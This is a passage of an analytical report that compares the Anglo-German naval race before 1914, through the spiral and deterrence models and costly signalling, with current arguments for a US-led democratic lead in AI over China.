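Political scientists have focused less on guilt than on whether firmness or conciliation would have worked better. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis contrasted two ways states go wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explains both for students.

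In the spiral model, the two sides have differences they could settle. One threatens or punishes the other and expects better behaviour. The other is frightened or angry and becomes more aggressive, so the first concludes that it was too mild. Concessions should therefore calm the conflict. In the deterrence model, one side has larger aims than it admits. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may ignore a later, serious warning. Concessions should therefore make matters worse, and only firmness will check the side with the larger aims.

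The rivalry supplies cases for both.

| Action | What followed | Model it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany challenges France over Morocco, 1905 | British and French staffs begin talks | Spiral |
| Britain cuts its programme and proposes a truce, 1906–07 | Germany moves to four capital ships a year | Deterrence |
| Britain orders eight capital ships, 1909 | Tirpitz gives up hope of a four-to-three ratio | Deterrence |
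| Lloyd George warns Germany over Morocco, 1911 | Germany passes the amendment of 1912 | Spiral |
| Britain promises two ships for each one Germany adds, 1912 | Tirpitz accepts 16 to 10 | Deterrence |
| Britain negotiates over colonies and the Baghdad railway, 1912–14 | Relations improve | Spiral |

Several of these cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The British cut of 1906 was a poor test of concessions, because the Liberals made it to save money and Germany had its own reasons for the amendment of 1908. Before Lloyd George spoke, Tirpitz already intended to ask for more ships in 1912. The colonial talks took place while Britain was also outbuilding Germany, so historians could credit either policy.

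German building responded little to British behaviour. Tirpitz timed his amendments largely to fill gaps in his own programme and to suit the mood of the Reichstag. British firmness changed what he thought he could achieve, but there is little sign that it changed what he wanted. The spiral model explains British behaviour better, because almost every German attempt at pressure brought Britain closer to France or led it to build more ships. The MIT notes list a mistaken belief that other states give way to threats as one cause of spirals, and Tirpitz's hope that the fleet would give Germany political leverage is a good example.

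The notes also complicate Crowe's argument that Britain needed the same policy whether Germany had a plan or was drifting. They recommend firmness most confidently against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it will read any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that do not see themselves that way, and the notes give "neurotic Wilhelmine states" as the example. If this is right, Crowe's two explanations of German conduct called for different policies.

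The same notes distinguish concessions that add to the other side's strength from those that do not. A colony in Africa would have given Germany little new power against Britain, while a smaller British fleet would have given it a great deal. This helps explain why British ministers were more willing to bargain over colonies than over ships.

Some scholars treat fear and blunder as compatible explanations. Xu (2016), in *Security Dilemma, Strategic Imbalance and Imperial Germany's Fragile Rise*, invokes the security dilemma but also holds that German errors contributed greatly to the war. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the powers' attempts to deter and coerce one another drove the arms race. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, points out that a spiral does not require misunderstanding. In one that stems from the security dilemma, a state understands what it is doing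 when it arms for safety. Grey's openness about British superiority in the March 1909 debate fits this description.

### What would have counted as reassurance

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), asks how a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful. Since other states learn nothing from a promise that a hostile state would also make, he answers that it must send a costly signal, a gesture that a peaceful state would be willing to make but a hostile one would not.

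Suppose that Germans thought Britain equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and that a peaceful Britain would certainly make a particular gesture. If a hostile Britain would make it with probability *q*, then Germans who see it should put the chance of a peaceful Britain at 1/(1 + *q*). They learn nothing when *q* is 1, since the chance stays at one half, but they can be about 91 percent confident when *q* is 0.1.

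Most British gestures had a *q* close to 1. Campbell-Bannerman's truce and Churchill's naval holiday would each have frozen a large British lead, so a government that wanted to keep Germany weak would gladly have offered either. Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer concluded that Churchill was sincere. Which of them was right hardly mattered for a German official trying to judge British aims. Grey's promise of March 1912 to make no unprovoked attack was weak evidence of those aims for the same reason, since a hostile government would have made it too.

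Britain could have sent better signals of its intentions. At The Hague in 1907 it could have accepted the American proposal to protect private property at sea. A government that planned to ruin German trade in a war would have been very reluctant to accept, so Germans would have learned a good deal if Britain had done so. They could learn much less from its refusal, because a peaceful Britain would also have wanted to keep the power to attack German trade in case Germany attacked France. When a country depends on its navy, the powers it would have to give up to reassure others are often the ones it needs for its own defence.

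The Germans did no better at reassuring the British. Wilhelm gave up nothing by offering an assurance at Kronberg about the final size of the fleet. The ship that Tirpitz dropped in 1912 was a small concession compared with the neutrality agreement Germany hoped to obtain. Tirpitz made a more serious mistake in 1909, when he refused to allow visits to shipyards. Germany would certainly have refused if it had been secretly building faster, so the refusal could only look bad, whatever his reason.

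The German army bill of 1913 came closest to a costly signal, because it took money that Tirpitz could have spent on ships. It somewhat reassured the Admiralty but alarmed France and Russia.

### The desire for recognition

Michelle Murray gives a different account of what Germany wanted in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, arguing that rising powers are unsure of their status and need established powers to accept them as equals. They try to make their rank look self-evident by acquiring the things that great powers have. Spoolstra (2020), in a summary of a talk on the book, lists these as a voice in world affairs, impressive weapons and a sphere of influence. On this view, the German battle fleet was a claim to rank, and the fear that Britain would deny it kept the race going and made a naval agreement impossible.

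Murray's main evidence is a comparison with the United States, which was also building a navy and expanding by force in the 1890s. Britain gave way over Venezuela, kept other powers out of the Spanish-American War and negotiated over a canal through Central America. British leaders spoke of a common Anglo-Saxon identity and came to treat American power as legitimate, and the two countries stayed at peace. Tirpitz had noticed the same contrast in February 1896, though he attributed it to American strength.

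Much of the German record fits an explanation based on prestige. Wilhelm and Admiral von Müller both treated the naval programme as a matter of national honour, and Tirpitz wrote in his memoirs that Germany's standing in 1911 rested mainly on prestige. The reaction to Churchill's "luxury" speech is perhaps the clearest example, since the word offended Germans more than the strategic argument did.

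Geography also explains, however, why Britain could safely recognise American naval power but not German. The American fleet was an ocean away and the United States had no large army that could cross to Britain, while the German fleet lay across the North Sea from an almost undefended coast. Germany wanted safety as well as recognition. When Bethmann Hollweg bargained with Britain in 1909 and 1912, he asked it to stay neutral in a continental war.

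If Murray is right, British assurances that the Royal Navy was defensive did not address many Germans' fear of being kept in second place. That fear was well founded, because every British proposal required Germany to accept a permanently smaller fleet.

### Agreement and missing evidence

Historians now largely agree that Tirpitz designed his fleet against Britain. Seligmann sees little serious controversy about this, and the remaining argument concerns Tirpitz's motive. Nobody has found a British Cabinet plan to attack Germany in peacetime. Bönker thinks Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it became open. He counts 45 British capital ships built or building when Britain entered the war, against 26 German ones. In his view, the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but losing it made German leaders more willing to take risks that July.

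Each remaining dispute would need different evidence to settle it. Historians could tell whether Tirpitz wanted a risk fleet or equality with Britain if they had a calculation from his office for the years after 1920 that showed whether he meant to stop at two thirds of British strength. The dispute between Seligmann and the revisionists requires documents in which the Admiralty gave its reasons for a particular ship or squadron between 1902 and 1906, since intelligence reports alone do not show how the Board used them. Rose's case depends on whether ministers discussed the effect of a Russian agreement on Germany before they made it. The Cabinet kept no minutes until December 1916, so historians must rely on private letters and the prime minister's reports to the King.

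Evidence for the status explanation would have to come from a moment when German leaders had to choose between safety and recognition. The 1912 talks came close, but Grey offered neither the neutrality Bethmann Hollweg wanted nor the equality that would have satisfied Wilhelm.

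## AI leads presented as protective: how far the comparison holds

British ministers argued that their naval lead protected Britain and threatened no peaceful state. Some Americans now argue similarly that the world will be safer if the United States and other democracies stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). They include company executives, policy analysts and government officials, and they do not all want the lead for the same purpose.

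### The proposal for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain "robust military superiority" and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Its adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies" than to face a superior enemy. Amodei hoped the advantage might last and called the best outcome an "eternal 1991".

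Amodei's entente is openly a coalition against a rival, unlike those of 1904 and 1907, and is closer to what German politicians accused Britain of building. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it would harm American security too.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei feared that the leading country in AI might become impossible to catch, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. He thought a country without comparable AI would then be as helpless as mice at war with humans. He wanted American companies not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He also admitted that democratic governments might abuse the same power, and compared them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects.

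In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic urged the American government to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese models. A month later, Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, defend one another, reject the use of AI for repression and keep full authority over their own affairs. Countries with less in common with the founders could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

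In the autumn Amodei began to ask for a slower pace as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) adds that he asked Congress to impose the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors.

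### What the two governments have said

The American government has talked more about winning than about protecting anyone. It titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Anthropic notes the plan's emphasis on exporting American AI technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that the plan mentions China only twice and ignores the political contest.

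Later statements are blunter. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 White House document that gives the national strategy as "to achieve global AI dominance". In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an "AI-first warfighting force". In May President Donald Trump postponed an order on oversight of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. On 2 June he signed a weaker order, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if the United States did not win in AI, "then it's game over".

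The closest thing to an official reassurance is a line in the National Defense Strategy of 2026 that proposes a "decent peace" on terms that favour Americans but that China could accept. Dodge and Hochberg quote this line only to dismiss it. A Chinese official therefore has to weigh a company's offer of shared benefits against a government's stated aim of dominance.

China's premier, Li Qiang, answered the Action Plan within days. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, he presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The proposals called for international cooperation, shared technology and common rules. Dodge and Hochberg regard the organisation as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules and to slow the leader. Their account is hostile, and they say Claude wrote most of the section in which it appears. Ferguson quotes a later passage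 in a Party journal in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and "special protection of national strategic assets".

The sharpest published reply to Amodei came from a technology analyst, Xiang Ligang, rather than an official. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang called Amodei's September essay "hostile" and "groundless". He also found it contradictory, since Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. Some Chinese engineers distrust the American AI companies as much as they distrust the American state. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wants everyone to have cheap and open access to the best AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide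 it.

### The case for a lead

Anthropic's argument is strongest on what would happen if the democracies did not lead. The company expects that China would then catch up or move ahead. Autocrats have always needed police and soldiers, who may refuse orders, and AI could do much of their work. AI could also change the military balance quickly, since a government might deploy a new capability within weeks of training a model.

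Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model could find and combine software flaws without human help. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

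A lead may also make AI safer. When two rivals are level, each is tempted to release models without proper tests, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A country that is well ahead can be more careful, and Anthropic believes such a country will also get further in safety talks with China.

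The naval record partly supports the claim that a lead is protective. Britain's lead protected it from invasion, and no British Cabinet used that lead to attack Germany in peacetime. Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 only after the British had shown they would outbuild him. But superiority did not produce a treaty, because Britain offered Germany too little in return.

Amodei's coalition is more generous on this point, since it offers a rival medicines, economic growth and eventually membership, but its terms of entry are much harsher. No British minister made peace with Germany conditional on changing how Wilhelm governed it. Amodei wanted democracies to use superior AI to "win the information war" and supply information that autocracies could not block. In his January essay, he favoured helping democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. There are good moral arguments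 for undermining a repressive government, but its leaders are very unlikely to see this as defensive.

### Two uses of history

Two papers from the summer of 2026 draw opposite lessons from earlier arms races. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and to the crises of the early 1960s. He wants an arms control agreement on AI, including limits on the spread of models as capable as Mythos. He argues that the Soviet Union put off such talks until it had caught up, but that China needs them now because it is behind and exposed.

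Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet cheating on nuclear agreements. They expect American courts to enforce any limits on AI at home while the CCP ignores them. They think the United States should deny China as much of the technology as it can and build as fast as possible.

The Anglo-German naval race is an awkward precedent for both papers, and neither mentions it. Germany had no naval treaty to break, because it refused the limits Britain offered. The talks failed even though each side could see most of what the other was building, so better verification alone would not have saved them. The comparisons below are this report's inferences from the two histories, not claims made by any of these writers.

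### Where the cases are alike

**The leader can withdraw its promises.** Crowe thought free trade helped make the Royal Navy tolerable abroad, but one election could have ended it. Amodei's coalition offers its benefits only to those who support it, and American policy can change with the presidency. Dodge and Hochberg recall that in 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was to take effect. Anthropic cannot make promises for the government, however sincere its executives are.

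Other countries share China's worry. According to a Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a growing number of governments fear depending on others for AI and are looking for alternatives, even less capable ones. Amodei's argument, like Crowe's, gives no reassurance to a country left outside the majority, and he means to isolate the coalition's "worst adversaries".

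**A slower race can keep the leader in front.** Churchill's naval holiday would have paused warship building in both countries while Britain was well ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei, that his company is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. Karpf is arguing against letting the industry regulate itself, but a Chinese official could make the same objection to the United States.

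Much depends on who slows down and by how much. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. This table uses an assumed lead of eight months and invented speeds, with progress measured in months of work at the normal pace.

| What happens over one year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue as normal | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
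| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 8 months |
| Americans go at half speed, Chinese as normal | 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Americans go at half speed, Chinese at a quarter | 6 months | 3 months | 11 months |

If both countries stop, as in a naval holiday, the United States keeps its full lead. If only the Americans slow down, they lose most of it, and Dodge and Hochberg expect this outcome from any agreement that China would secretly break. The last row shows that the United States could slow its own companies and still extend its lead if it held China back even more. Amodei's September essay combined these two policies. Global Times quotes his hope that measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

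Anthropic's six-week delay is a better gesture than Churchill's offers in that it did not depend on a rival stopping first. It is still a weak signal to Beijing, because other American companies could carry on training, and Amodei justified the delay on safety grounds while insisting that China must not get there first.

Britain could stop German ships, and the United States and its allies can withhold advanced chips that China needs. The American position is more openly hostile. In peacetime Britain let German trade pass and only occasionally threatened to stop it, as it did over the Transvaal in 1897, while the United States already restricts chip sales to China. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and Anthropic cites a study that estimates the advantage would be 11 times if the US government tightened its export rules.

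Germany imported goods through neutral Rotterdam despite the British blockade, just as Chinese companies now get access to restricted chips through third countries. According to a press report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in data centres in South-East Asia. Anthropic wants Washington to close this route, much as Britain moved from searching cargoes to rationing the imports of Germany's neighbours. Enforcement would again involve the Dutch, because the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

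The comparison is also limited because a chip shortage does not cause hunger, as a naval blockade can, and because China can retaliate. Ferguson notes that China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium and can build data centres faster than the United States.

**Fear of a strike before the weaker side is ready.** After Mythos, a Chinese analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might reasonably expect the United States to act, perhaps with a cyberattack, before China completes its military build-up, and might decide to move first. The obvious target would be Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports.

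Germany's plan to seize Denmark for fear of a "Copenhagen" would likewise have harmed a third country. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned of a related possibility, that rivals might sabotage a bid for AI dominance.

There is much less evidence of Chinese fear than of German fear. For the latter, historians have Bülow's private letters and the Danish plan. Ferguson quotes no Chinese official who expects an American attack, and Chen writes only of risks and protection. But it is easy to find published statements that could prompt such a fear. Amodei suggested that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a nuclear launch. He meant this as a reason to keep such AI from China, but a Chinese planner could read it as a description of what the United States hopes to gain. Fisher's talk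 of seizing the German fleet alarmed Berlin, although no Cabinet ever adopted the idea.

### Where they differ

Rivals could count battleships years before they went to sea, but AI models are much harder to observe. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft a legal brief, plan a fraud and help to design a protein, with no change that an inspector could find. There is also no agreement on what to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities count as a lead, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. In 1909 the British overestimated the German programme even though they could count its ships, so errors about AI are likely to be larger.

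Chips are easier to track than models. Dodge and Hochberg deny that inspectors could enforce a limit on computing power, but they also want the United States to keep chips, cloud access and chip-making tools away from China. If American officials can trace the hardware well enough to withhold it, they can probably trace it well enough to count some of it. The smuggling that Dodge and Hochberg describe makes it harder both to withhold hardware and to count it.

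Private firms lead in AI, whereas Vickers and Krupp built what their governments ordered. Anthropic itself decided which organisations would see Mythos first. Churchill could offer to lay down no ships for a year because the Admiralty ordered them all, but an American president would need a law, or the companies' consent, to make a similar offer. The firms also profit from the lead they describe as protective. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market flotation in November 2026, according to Ortutay. This financial interest gives foreigners a reason they did not have with Grey to discount Anthropic's argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

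Britain was defending naval supremacy it had held for generations. The United States is also ahead in AI, but the proposals are for a larger lead over China than it has ever had. The justifications also differ. A German might resent Grey's argument that the two fleets were not equally dangerous, but he could check it against a map and the size of the two armies. Amodei and Anthropic rest their case mainly on the difference between democratic and authoritarian government. Many people outside China accept that difference, but the CCP cannot do so without conceding that it is unfit to hold power.

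Several of the writers who want a lead in AI also fear that people may lose control of it, and Bauschard asks why they assume that the United States would still control a system powerful enough to dominate the world. The risk of losing control gives the United States and China a common danger that Britain and Germany lacked, because battleships could not act without their crews. Amodei is generally sceptical about cooperation with China, but he thinks that restraint on biological weapons may be possible because "even dictatorships" do not want terrorists to have them. Such a bargain would not require either side to accept second place.

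The last difference is time. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. But if AI soon starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Both possibilities encourage haste, because a leader whose advantage will soon vanish is tempted to use it, and a rival who may never catch up has a strong reason to interfere early. Tirpitz expected his danger zone to last about twenty years and tried to get through it quietly, while Amodei has publicly named the next three to five years as the ones that matter. British and German officials could argue about ratios from 1908 to 1914 without either navy gaining a decisive advantage, but American and Chinese negotiators might not have that long.
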